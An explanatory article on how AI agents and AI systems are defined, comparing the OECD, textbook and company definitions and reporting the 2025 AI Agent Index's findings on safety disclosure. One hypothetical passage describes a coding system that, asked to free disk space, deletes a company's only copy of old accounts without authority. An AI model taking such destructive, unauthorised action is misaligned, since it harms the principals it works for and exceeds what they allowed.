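# How AI agents and other kinds of AI system are defined and told apart

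## Why sort AI systems into kinds?

In the broadest sense, an artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a system that perceives an environment and acts on it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig popularised this view of AI with a textbook in the 1990s. By this definition, a robotic vacuum cleaner and a computer-controlled character in a video game are both agents. Companies now mostly use the term more narrowly, for a language model with software around it that lets it search the web, edit files or book a flight. Governments and standards bodies have written their own definitions, which do not all agree. Other named kinds of AI include tools, swarms of independent units, and extenders, which augment a person's own abilities.

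People who judge what can go wrong with an AI system need to know what kind of system it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, agents carry heightened risks because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm. To act on this warning, a hospital or a ministry has to know which of its systems are agents. Similarly, *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) points out that people will see the risks of AI in vehicles differently depending on whether they expect it to assist human drivers or to replace them.

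### From a model to a system to a use

A model is a trained network that maps inputs to outputs. For the neural networks behind most current AI, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the layout of the calculations that use those numbers). An AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, a model that became useful to the public only inside ChatGPT, a system. A system can also be built around a hand-written program instead of a model.

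In everyday usage, vendors, journalists and government agencies often call the whole product a "model", perhaps because, as *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) observes, an outsider cannot tell whether one trained network or several parts produced the answer. That paper treats anything the creator intends others to modify, such as the standing instructions or the retrieval of documents, as separate from the model. This test does not make clear whether a hand-written filter that the vendor does not let others change is part of the model. Sun and colleagues' definition excludes such a filter because it is neither a trained parameter nor part of the architecture.

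The word "model" can also mislead readers of older writing on AI. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, a model is knowledge of how the world works, which an agent uses to predict the effects of its actions, while another part of the agent chooses the action. A modern language model often chooses the action itself.

On its own, a language model takes in text, returns text and stops, with no memory from one call to the next. The scaffold is the software that adds memory, tools and repeated turns. Suppose a programmer asks a coding system to repair a fault. The scaffold first assembles an input from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the programmer's request. The model returns text, which may include a tool call, a structured request to run an outside program, such as the project's tests. The model can't run anything itself, so the scaffold runs the tests and adds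 the result to the record. It then sends the longer record back to the model and repeats the cycle until it meets a stopping condition.

Practitioners have not agreed on names for the software around an AI model. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, separates the scaffold (instructions, tool descriptions, memory) from the harness (the loop that calls the model and executes its requests). *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude developer Anthropic, treats the two words as synonyms. The wider sense, which includes the loop, is more useful when the question is simply what surrounds the model.

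The last part of the system is its permissions, which determine which files it may change, whether it can reach the internet, and whether a person must approve an action first. Engineers use the term "sandboxing" for restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly. A coding system that works on a disposable copy of a project can do limited damage, but the same model and scaffold could do much more with access to a company's live customer database.

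A test of a model alone can therefore miss what the finished system does. Anthropic says that when it evaluates "an agent", it is evaluating the scaffold and the model working together. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that where the surrounding software adds a great deal to a model's abilities, the company that built the system is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility for managing risk. The paper also grants that many such systems do not meaningfully advance the frontier of what AI can do, and that it is hard to find the providers that matter among a large number.

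The last step is to consider how the system is used. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) separates the model from the use and the context because each can bring its own risks. Its questions about context are who interacts with the model, who will use its output, and what that output will become part of. A program that condenses long documents might help a journalist skim reports in one office and help a doctor write discharge letters in another. The software is identical, but an omitted sentence would do far more harm in the doctor's office. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) therefore treats the "system-in-use" as the thing to govern, rather than the model or tool alone.

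Courts and regulators have already had to deal with these boundaries. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, for producing obscene material. The distinction between model and system decided who was guilty, because the court found that components of the application, which the developers of the underlying model had not built, had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may already have affected the model in ways that disclosures could not change. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of faces. It went on operating in most of the United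 States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this split was mainly due to differences in privacy law, so the case is weaker evidence that the boundaries matter.

### Autonomy and principals

Autonomy is a system's capacity to act without step-by-step direction from outside. It comes in degrees, and it is a property of the system more than of the model. For example, requiring a person to approve every command makes a coding system less autonomous without changing the model's parameters. A system can be autonomous even if a person started the process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses the word for what a system can do without human involvement after people have delegated something to it.

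A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts, and a system may have several. When an employee tells a coding system to clean up a database, the employee gives the instruction, the employer owns the data, and the system's supplier has written standing instructions that neither may have seen. A system that needs very little direction can still act for a principal, as a solicitor does.

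### The OECD definition of an AI system

Sorting AI systems into kinds requires some idea of what an AI system is, and the OECD's definition is the most influential. Member countries approved the current wording in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum in March. The definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system with explicit or implicit objectives that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness, meaning how much they continue to change after deployment.

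According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, the countries deliberately defined an "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is more tangible for policy to work with. The 2019 version said "human-defined objectives". The revision dropped "human-defined", and the memorandum's examples suggest why. A game-playing program may have an objective that its developer wrote directly into the code. A driving system with the rule "stop at a red light" has the objective of avoiding accidents only implicitly. A large language model picks up its objectives from the text it learns to imitate, and its engineers may not know what those objectives are. The memorandum still traces the setting of objectives, in every case, to a human who began the development.

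"Infers" is also broader than it seems, covering both a finished system working out an answer and the earlier stage in which developers derive a model from data. Hand-built systems that reason from rules qualify too. The OECD's example is Deep Blue, the chess computer, whose engineers gave it the rules of the game. Its good moves came largely from searching through possible continuations.

The OECD's definition is intentionally very broad. It covers both simple and complex systems, and the OECD expects that people who apply it in a specific context may need additional criteria to narrow it. A face recogniser and a program that runs a company's purchasing can both satisfy every clause. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 policy and standards documents, along with the academic literature, and found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's, as does their unclear boundary between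 model and system. The definition gives governments a shared starting point, but it doesn't distinguish one kind of AI system from another.

### Artefacts and techniques

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start that work by distinguishing artefacts from techniques, which people often confuse. They define an artefact as a broad conception of what an AI system is or will be like, such as an autonomous agent or a personal assistant. A technique is a method for building one, such as deep learning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or a search algorithm. They list ten artefacts, including the agent.

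Their example is a classifier, a system that assigns each input to a category, such as whether a loan application looks risky. Its builders might use a deep neural network, which computes the answer from a mass of numerical parameters, so nobody can easily say why one applicant failed. Or they might use a simple decision tree, which applies a series of questions such as "Is the income above this amount?", so anyone can follow the path to the answer. The artefact is a classifier in both cases, and only the technique makes the first one hard to interpret. The tree must be simple, because one with thousands of branches would also be hard to follow, and the authors add the condition that its questions concern the original attributes of the case.

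The opposite can also happen, when a change of artefact brings new concerns. Work on vehicles in the 1980s and 1990s, such as the European Prometheus project, focused on driver assistance and communication between cars. Later projects aimed to build self-driving cars, a different artefact with much broader safety concerns, whatever method its builders use. Techniques also changed as computer vision improved and cameras could replace more limited sensors, which introduced the weaknesses of machine perception.

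Distinguishing an AI artefact from the technique used to build it helps show how widely a finding applies. A researcher who studies how to interrupt an agent trained by reinforcement learning has studied one artefact combined with one technique. The result may not hold for an agent built around a language model, even though both are called agents. Artefact and technique are not fully independent, because some techniques suit some artefacts better than others, and reinforcement learning suits agents in particular. The OECD's definition combines the two, describing what AI systems do and, through the word "infers", partly how people build them.

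### Thresholds, scales and useful descriptions

Definitions of a kind of AI system also differ in form. Some set a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. Laws usually need one, because a company has to be able to tell whether a duty applies to it. But two nearly identical systems can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the threshold can change over time. For example, software that reads printed text from images once counted as AI. The OECD notes that most of the public no longer thinks of it that way, even though it uses textbook AI methods.

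Others use a scale to describe how much of a property a system has. A scale preserves differences that a threshold ignores, but someone must still decide what to measure and how to treat a system that scores high on one property and low on another. The OECD combines the two. Its definition works as a threshold for what counts as an AI system, but treats autonomy as a matter of degree. In the accompanying explanation, the OECD acknowledges that AI and other software lie on a continuum with no clear dividing line.

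A definition can also be a description that an observer finds useful for some purpose. In a city full of self-driving cars, an engineer investigating a collision may treat one car as a single agent with its own sensors and decisions, while a planner studying a traffic jam may treat all the cars together as a swarm. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention both views, which can apply to the same cars. Labels that depend on the observer may work well for the engineer and the planner, but they are of little use to a regulator.

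### What a classification should achieve

A classification of AI systems should cover the cases, separate them from one another, outlast changes of method, and serve a purpose that its makers have stated. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had much the same aims when they drew up their list of AI artefacts. They wanted a list that had as little overlap as possible, did not depend on technique, stayed stable over time, and covered actual and potential systems as fully as possible. Members of a mixed group of researchers first proposed lists independently, then revised them in rounds until they nearly agreed. They concede that some overlaps and borderline cases remain.

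These aims conflict. The easiest way to cover every case is to write a definition so broad that it distinguishes nothing. A 2023 American executive order came close to this by defining an AI system to include any software that operates "in whole or in part using AI". It is also hard to write a definition that lasts. Sun and colleagues found that the meanings of "AI model" and "AI system" had shifted with the dominant technology rather than through deliberate refinement. Definitions from around 2016 treated a model as something built for one task, but by 2023 lawmakers were writing about "general-purpose" models.

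The purpose of a classification determines which compromises are acceptable. Someone drafting a law needs terms that non-specialists can apply, as Sun and colleagues stress, and may accept a crude boundary to get them. An engineer looking for the cause of a failure can accept less precise categories if they help identify the right component. In 2026 the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* proposed that policymakers distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact to direct governance efforts. These criteria suit that purpose, but they would be less useful to a programmer who wants to know whether a fault lies in the model or in the scaffold.

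### Six systems to try definitions on

Definitions are easier to judge against particular machines than in the abstract. These six differ in what they sense, what they can change and how closely a person is involved:

- a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off to keep it near a set value;
- a medical image classifier, which takes a scan and returns an estimate of whether it shows a disease;
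- a chat-only language model, which answers typed messages with text and has no access to any tools;
- a coding system with terminal access, such as Claude Code, in which a language model and its scaffold read files, edit them and run commands on a computer;
- a drone fleet, whose aircraft each carry their own sensors and motors and exchange signals to survey an area together;
- a driver-assistance system, which helps to steer and brake a car while a person remains at the wheel and responsible for the driving.

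## What have researchers meant by an agent?

Computer scientists have used "agent" in different ways since the 1970s, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the word still has no widely accepted definition. The best-known attempts to define it date from the mid-1990s, soon after building agents became a popular subject in AI. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "What is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "What is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers. They accepted that people could build useful software without agreeing on terms, but worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, used so loosely that it confused the researchers themselves.

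In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten definitions of an agent then in use. They suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that theirs had too.

### Anything that perceives and acts

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook (1995), defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors. A person has eyes and ears as sensors, and hands, legs and a mouth as effectors. A robot has cameras as sensors and motors as effectors. A software agent receives and outputs strings of bits.

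*Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli, describes an agent's behaviour as a function from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. The function is written *f* : *P*\* → *A*, where *P* is the set of things the agent can perceive at one moment, *P*\* is the set of all sequences of such perceptions, and *A* is the set of actions. The slides give the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks up the dirt if its current square is dirty, and otherwise moves to the other square.

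This definition gave researchers one way to describe very different machines without specifying how they work inside. Russell and Norvig did not intend it to exclude much. They placed the demanding conditions on the *rational* agent, which always takes the action it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and what its designers built in. An outside observer chooses the measure, so the agent does not need to represent a goal. Russell and Norvig also use "autonomy" in an unusual sense, to mean how far a system's behaviour depends on its own experience instead of its designer's knowledge. A vehicle that drives itself entirely by built-in rules has little autonomy in this sense.

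### The weak and strong notions

Wooldridge and Jennings asked for more. They collected the most common usage into what they called a weak notion of agency, which applies to a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
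- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in time;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, as well as responding to events.

Wooldridge's chapter *Intelligent Agents* (1999) makes it clearer what such properties exclude. One example is the "object", a standard building block of software that combines data with procedures for working on it. An object can control its own data, but once its author has made a procedure public, any other part of the program can run that procedure. The object cannot refuse, so it lacks control over its own behaviour.

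Another case is a compiler, which translates a program into a form that a computer can run. A compiler has a goal in a limited sense, because its author wrote it to produce a correct translation. But it takes an input, computes an output and stops, which assumes that nothing relevant will change in the meantime and that someone will still want the result. Either assumption can fail in a changing environment, and a system then has to detect the change and adjust. Wooldridge thought it was easy to build a system that only pursues goals or only reacts to events, but hard to build one that balances the two, and he considered this problem essentially unsolved.

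Under the strong notion, used mostly by AI researchers, an agent is a system that has the four properties and is also designed or described in terms normally reserved for humans, such as belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings suggest that such a description needs at least one attitude about how the world is, such as a belief, and at least one that guides action, such as a desire.

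Almost anything can be described as having beliefs and desires. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which can be described as an agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is consistent but useless, because the switch's mechanism is simple enough to explain directly. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires terms like "belief" and "desire", which excludes the light switch.

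### Franklin and Graesser's payroll program

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They saw that Russell and Norvig's definition could not do this by itself. If an environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then every program senses and acts, and so counts as an agent.

They themselves define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it will sense later. The agenda can count as the system's own even if a designer supplied the goals. They add that nobody else has to feed an agent its input or interpret its output.

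Franklin and Graesser wanted to exclude a payroll program, which reads records of hours and salaries and puts out payments. They give two reasons why it is not an agent, even though one could say that it senses the world through its input and acts on the world through its output. The program's output does not normally affect what it senses later, because paying the staff in March does not alter the hours they report in April. It also lacks continuity over time, since it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again.

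The first reason is weaker than the second, because many payroll programs keep a running total of each employee's pay and tax for the year and read it back the following month, so their output does become part of their later input. The continuity requirement is harder for a payroll program to meet, although Franklin and Graesser, discussing a rival definition from IBM, wondered what to say about one that called itself on a certain day of the month. They expected their definition to fail in borderline cases, as they thought any definition of a real-world concept would.

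They also compared two spell checkers. One is an add-on that checks a document when the writer asks, and it doesn't count as an agent for the same reasons as the payroll program. The other watches the writer type and corrects mistakes on the fly, and it "might well be an agent". Both do the same job, so a program's job doesn't determine whether it is an agent. Surroundings also matter, because a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in the dark, where it can't sense anything.

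### The agent in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent is one side of a loop. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, use "agent" for the learner and decision maker and "environment" for everything outside it. At each time step *t*:

1. the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, Sₜ;
2. it selects an action, Aₜ;
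3. one step later it receives a number called the reward, Rₜ₊₁, and finds itself in a new state, Sₜ₊₁.

Repeating these steps produces a sequence that begins S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂. The environment is described by the probabilities *p*(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*), which give the chance of arriving in state *s*′ with reward *r* after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. In a task with a final step *T*, the agent seeks to maximise the expected total of the rewards still to come, Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T.

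One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. When its battery is high, it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When the battery is low, it can also go back to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if it runs out of power and someone has to rescue it. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so the agent has to learn when finding more cans now is worth the risk of running out of power later.

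This adds learning and a goal expressed as a number that comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto were setting up a mathematical problem, not trying to sort machines into agents and non-agents. They explain in a footnote that engineers would call the agent a "controller", and that they preferred "agent" because more readers would understand it.

As a rule, they also count anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, which usually includes a robot's own motors and sensors. Russell and Norvig count the sensors and effectors as part of the agent, so the two textbooks put the boundary between agent and environment in different places for the same robot.

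### The definitions applied to three systems

The table applies each definition to the thermostat, the medical image classifier and the chat-only language model. Some verdicts come from the original texts. Franklin and Graesser explicitly count the thermostat as an agent, and Russell and Norvig's list of agents includes a program that categorises satellite images and an English tutor that exchanges typed text with students. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions.

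| Definition | Thermostat | Image classifier | Chat-only language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes. It senses the temperature and switches the heating. | Yes. It takes in pixels and puts out a category. | Yes. It takes in typed words and puts out text. |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No. It reacts without help, but has no communication language and takes no initiative. | No. It runs only when someone gives it a scan. | No. It communicates well, but only answers and never takes the initiative. |
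| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong notion | No. It fails the weak notion, and a mechanical description is simpler. | No. It fails the weak notion, and "input to output" describes it well enough. | No, because it fails the weak notion. Describing it in terms of beliefs can still be useful. |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes. It runs continuously, and the heating changes the temperature that it measures next. | No. Its estimate does not normally change the next scan, and it stops after each one. | Probably not. Its answers affect the next message, but it stops after each answer. |
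| Sutton and Barto | No. It makes decisions but does not learn from reward. | No. In use it receives no reward, and its output does not shape what comes next. | Not in ordinary use. It can be one while developers train it with rewards. |

Russell and Norvig's definition covers all three systems because it requires only perception and action. Franklin and Graesser's definition also requires that an agent's actions affect what it senses later, which separates the thermostat from the classifier. Both systems turn a measurement into an output, but only the thermostat's output normally affects its later measurements.

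The chat-only model is harder to classify, but it fails the clause about time. Its answer usually affects what the user writes next, so it passes the test that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. However, its computation ends with each answer and starts again only when the user writes another message. Someone could object that the conversation lasts for an hour and that the chat system, unlike the model, is present throughout. But the system still waits for the user to supply every input, as Franklin and Graesser's payroll program does.

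By their definition, a thermostat is an agent and a language model that can discuss philosophy probably isn't. The definition concerns how a system is connected to its surroundings, not how clever it is.

The thermostat's status also changed within Wooldridge's own work. It does not meet the four conditions of 1995, but in his 1999 chapter Wooldridge defined an agent more loosely, as a computer system in some environment that can act autonomously to meet its design objectives. He said that any control system could be viewed as one, and gave the example of a thermostat that turns the heating on if it is too cold and off if the temperature is fine. He now required reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability only of an *intelligent* agent, and thought nobody would be tempted to call a thermostat that.

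### Do the broad definitions admit too much?

One objection to the broad definitions is that they exclude almost nothing. Russell and Norvig themselves treat a clock as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing, and a calculator's square-root function as an agent whose action is to display a number. *Agents*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, goes further and lists the wind, gravity and a lamp as agents. Poole and Mackworth distinguish "purposive" agents, which prefer some states of the world to others, but they regard purpose as a modelling assumption that may or may not be appropriate, even for a dog.

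Russell and Norvig reply that they meant the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, they give the example of a pocket calculator. One could view it as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that would hardly help anyone understand it. They add that AI deals with the more interesting end of a spectrum, where machines have substantial computing resources and their tasks require difficult decisions.

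The reply works for Russell and Norvig's purpose. A student designing a robot taxi benefits from listing what it can perceive, what it can do and what counts as success, even though the same exercise would work for a clock. But a hospital cannot use this tool to determine which of its systems need extra precautions, because Russell and Norvig offer only a rough guide to when the analysis is worth making.

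Franklin and Graesser quote the same reply with approval, but the objection also applies to their narrower definition, which includes bacteria as well as thermostats. They concede that this class is probably too large to be useful, so they treat the definition as a base. For particular purposes, people can add properties such as learning from experience, communicating with other agents or moving from one machine to another. "Mobile, learning agents", for example, are a smaller and more informative class.

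Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, narrows the class differently, by where a system's course of action comes from. Some software monitors a cluster of computers and applies a known sequence of corrections whenever the cluster drifts from its intended state. It may run for years without help, but its developer fixed the response to each situation in advance. Foster contrasts this with systems built on language models that work out a course of action after receiving a goal. A thermostat, with its two fixed rules, belongs with the monitoring software.

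### Acting for someone else

"Agent" also has an older meaning in law and economics, where it refers to someone who acts for a principal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the examples of company directors, who owe duties to shareholders, and attorneys, who have obligations to their clients. Agency law covers matters such as the scope of an agent's authority, the duties of disclosure and loyalty, and when the agent may delegate work.

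Franklin and Graesser noticed that the definitions of their day mixed this meaning with the plainer one of something that acts. They defined the plainer one, reasoning that anyone who acts for another must first be able to act. The IBM definition they reviewed used the other meaning. It described intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for a user or another program, with some independence and some knowledge of what the user wants.

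Acting on an environment is different from acting for someone, which requires a principal who has given the system authority. A bacterium does only the first. So does a computer virus, which Franklin and Graesser class as a software agent even though the owner of an infected machine never gave it permission to do anything.

The two meanings also draw attention to different failures. Suppose an employee asks a coding system to free up disk space, and it deletes the company's only copy of some old accounts. It performed well as a system acting on an environment, since it found large files, removed them and confirmed that there was more space. But it failed as a system acting for the company, because nobody had given it authority to destroy the accounts. Checking its sensors and actions would not reveal that mistake without also asking whom it was working for and what they had allowed.

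Both meanings appear in the definitions that AI companies now use. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which includes a principal. They also quote Anthropic's description, which refers to language models that direct their own processes and use of tools and doesn't mention a principal.

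## When does a chatbot or a scripted program become an agent?

Developers can write the software around a language model so that the program's code determines when to call the model, or so that the model's output determines what the program does next. Most accounts of when a chatbot or script becomes an agent depend on this choice, but AI companies describe it in different ways.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI define an agent

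Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, divides "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the order in which models and tools run. In an agent, the model decides which steps to take and which tools to use.

Anthropic has also worded the definition in other ways. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) adds that agents work with "minimum human input". A 2026 Anthropic post leaves out that condition and defines an agent as "an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use".

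OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It excludes simple chatbots and programs that label a text as positive or negative, because they do not use a language model to control how the work proceeds. In an agent, the model manages the work, detects when it is complete, and can correct its actions or hand control back to the user. It also has tools for gathering information and taking action, and chooses among them as the situation changes, "always operating within clearly defined guardrails".

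The two companies also use "workflow" differently. For Anthropic, a workflow is a kind of system distinct from an agent. For OpenAI, it is the series of steps needed to reach the user's goal, such as booking a restaurant, and an agent carries out those steps.

### One expense claim in three designs

Suppose an employee returns from a two-night trip and submits a hotel bill, a taxi receipt and a restaurant bill. The company wants software to check the claim against its spending policy and pay it if it complies. Developers could use the same language model in three designs.

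In a fixed chain of prompts, the code first prompts the model to copy the dates and amounts into a table. The code then compares the amounts with the company's limits and stops the claim if any is too high. Otherwise it prompts the model to write a confirmation and sends the payment. The model can affect the outcome, for example by miscopying 48 as 84, but the programmer decided in advance how the code responds to any amount in the table.

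In a branching design, the model sorts the claim into one of three groups: routine, missing receipt or foreign currency. The code then carries out the steps that the programmer wrote for that group. The model makes one decision about what happens next, choosing from options the programmer set.

When the model runs in a loop, it receives the claim, the policy and tools for opening receipts, searching travel bookings, emailing staff and making payments. It opens the hotel bill and finds a charge for three nights, then searches the bookings and finds a trip planned for two. It emails the employee, who replies with the airline's notice of a cancelled flight. The model then pays the claim and writes a closing message, even though nobody wrote a path for cancelled flights. The scaffold can still end the run after a set number of turns. In OpenAI's software kit for agents, a run also ends when the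 model replies without calling a tool, so the model's output can signal that the task is done.

| Design | Who decides the next step? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | The programmer, in advance | A workflow, of the type it calls "prompt chaining" | It arguably fits the short definition, but not the detailed conditions |
| Branching | The model chooses a branch, and the programmer has fixed the steps within it | A workflow, of the type it calls "routing" | Unclear, because the model controls only one decision |
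| Loop | The model, after seeing each result, within limits that people set | An agent | An agent, if it has guardrails and can hand control back |

The fixed chain shows that OpenAI's short definition is broader than its detailed conditions. The employee submits a claim and receives the money, so from their point of view the chain accomplishes a task independently. The detailed conditions exclude it because of how it works inside, which the employee can't see. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* gives another short definition, a system that can "plan, decide, and act independently to achieve a goal". The chain doesn't fit this one because it doesn't plan.

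The branching design is harder to classify. OpenAI's developer guide includes a "triage agent" that reads a customer's message and passes the conversation to technical support, sales or order management. Anthropic's guide also describes a system that sorts customer messages by type, but classifies it as a workflow. The two examples are built differently, because OpenAI's model makes the transfer with a tool call and another agent takes over. But in both, the model chooses one destination from a short list. A diagram on an OpenAI product page about agents shows a customer lookup leading to either "Analyze bills" or "No past bills", which looks much like a workflow in Anthropic's sense.

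Anthropic's "orchestrator-workers" pattern is hard to classify under its own distinction. A central model divides a task into parts, delegates them to other models and combines their results. Anthropic's guide lists this pattern as a workflow, although it describes the central model as choosing the parts based on the input. The code fixes only the general order of dividing, delegating and combining. Whether the programmer or the model chooses the next step therefore depends on how finely one divides the process into steps. Developers may find it more useful to ask who makes each decision than to classify the whole system as a workflow or an agent.

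Taken literally, OpenAI's guardrails condition means that a loop that can make payments but has no guardrails is not an agent. This makes sense in a guide that teaches developers to build agents well, but someone investigating an accident would probably want the definition to include badly built agents.

The distinction between workflows and agents also doesn't show how much harm a system can do. A fixed chain with access to the company's bank account could overpay thousands of claims, while a loop that can only read receipts and draft recommendations can't pay anyone. The distinction is a better guide to how well developers can predict what a system will do. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. For example, if each step in a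 loop had a 98% chance of being right, and errors were independent and never corrected, a 20-step run would be free of errors only about two-thirds of the time. A real loop may do better because the model receives the result of each tool call and can use it to detect mistakes.

In a response to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, Anthropic called the lack of a settled definition of an agent "in some ways" a healthy sign, because developers are still experimenting with very different designs. But the programmer Simon Willison complained in *Building effective agents*, a blog post about Anthropic's guide, that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. Willison collects definitions of the word, and in May 2026 he added a remark by Boris Mann that "11 AI agents" means about as much as 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs.

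### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. To decide which products to include, they used four properties from earlier research rather than proposing a new definition of an agent. A product had to have all four, and for most of them the researchers set a minimum that they could check.

| Property | What it means | Minimum for inclusion |
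|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system can make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user | The user and the system at least share the planning and the work, which is the second of five levels on a published scale |
| Goal complexity | The system can break a high-level objective into smaller goals and plan over time | It can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, from a high-level request without step-by-step instructions |
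| Environmental interaction | The system can change its surroundings substantially, and does more than converse | It has write access to a computer and can choose its tools |
| Generality | The system can handle vague instructions and adapt to new, related tasks | No numerical test |

These minimums make the properties easier to check but are weaker than the properties themselves. Staufer and colleagues give "make money" as an example of a complex goal, but a system could make three tool calls just by looking up three flights. The count also depends on how developers design the tools, since one call that runs a long program can do more than twenty small ones.

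A product also had to meet at least one of three tests of impact:

- public interest, meaning at least 10,000 online searches or, for open-source projects, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub;
- a developer worth at least $1 billion;
- a developer that belonged to a recognised group, such as the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

Finally, it had to be usable by the public, work with little configuration and no software engineering, and be capable of general-purpose tasks.

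Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates by asking AI research tools for significant agents. They checked these against existing lists, consulted two experts on Chinese products, and selected 30. They sorted the 30 by how people use them:

- 12 chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code and Manus;
- 5 browser-based agents, such as Perplexity Comet, which click and type on web pages or operate a phone or computer;
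- 13 enterprise products, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, with which businesses automate their processes.

The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each product, including eight about safety, evaluation and impact. Across the 30 products, they found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. The share was 66% for enterprise products, 60% for browser-based agents and 44% for chat applications. Twenty-five products had no published results from internal safety tests. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

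A company with an empty field may still have done safety work, because the researchers used only public information and did not test the products. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The eight fields also include known incidents and benchmark scores, so some gaps may mean only that nobody has reported an incident. The finding is strong evidence about what companies publish but much weaker evidence about how safe their products are.

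### What the Index leaves out

The Index excludes tools for one profession, such as legal analysis software, and tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. It includes Claude Code because people can use it for general tasks by having it write and run programs. The Index also excludes systems that companies use only internally, frameworks for building agents, and products without enough public interest or a prominent enough developer. The expense-claim loop, which Anthropic and OpenAI would probably call an agent, would not qualify because it does only one job.

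Because of these choices, the 56% figure describes prominent, general-purpose products, many from companies with the money to test and document their systems. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller agents may show different patterns, and that systems used inside leading AI companies are much more opaque. An agent for a regulated profession could also have more safety documents than a general one, because its customers may have to ask for them.

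Including the 13 enterprise products also raises the share of safety fields with no public information, from 49% to 56%. Staufer and colleagues describe these products as typically "workflow builders with agentic actions within nodes", meaning that a customer arranges a sequence of steps and a model has some freedom within each step. Anthropic would call at least some of the resulting systems workflows rather than agents. The gap in public information is large either way, but its size depends partly on which products the researchers counted as agents.

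### How the first Index drew the line

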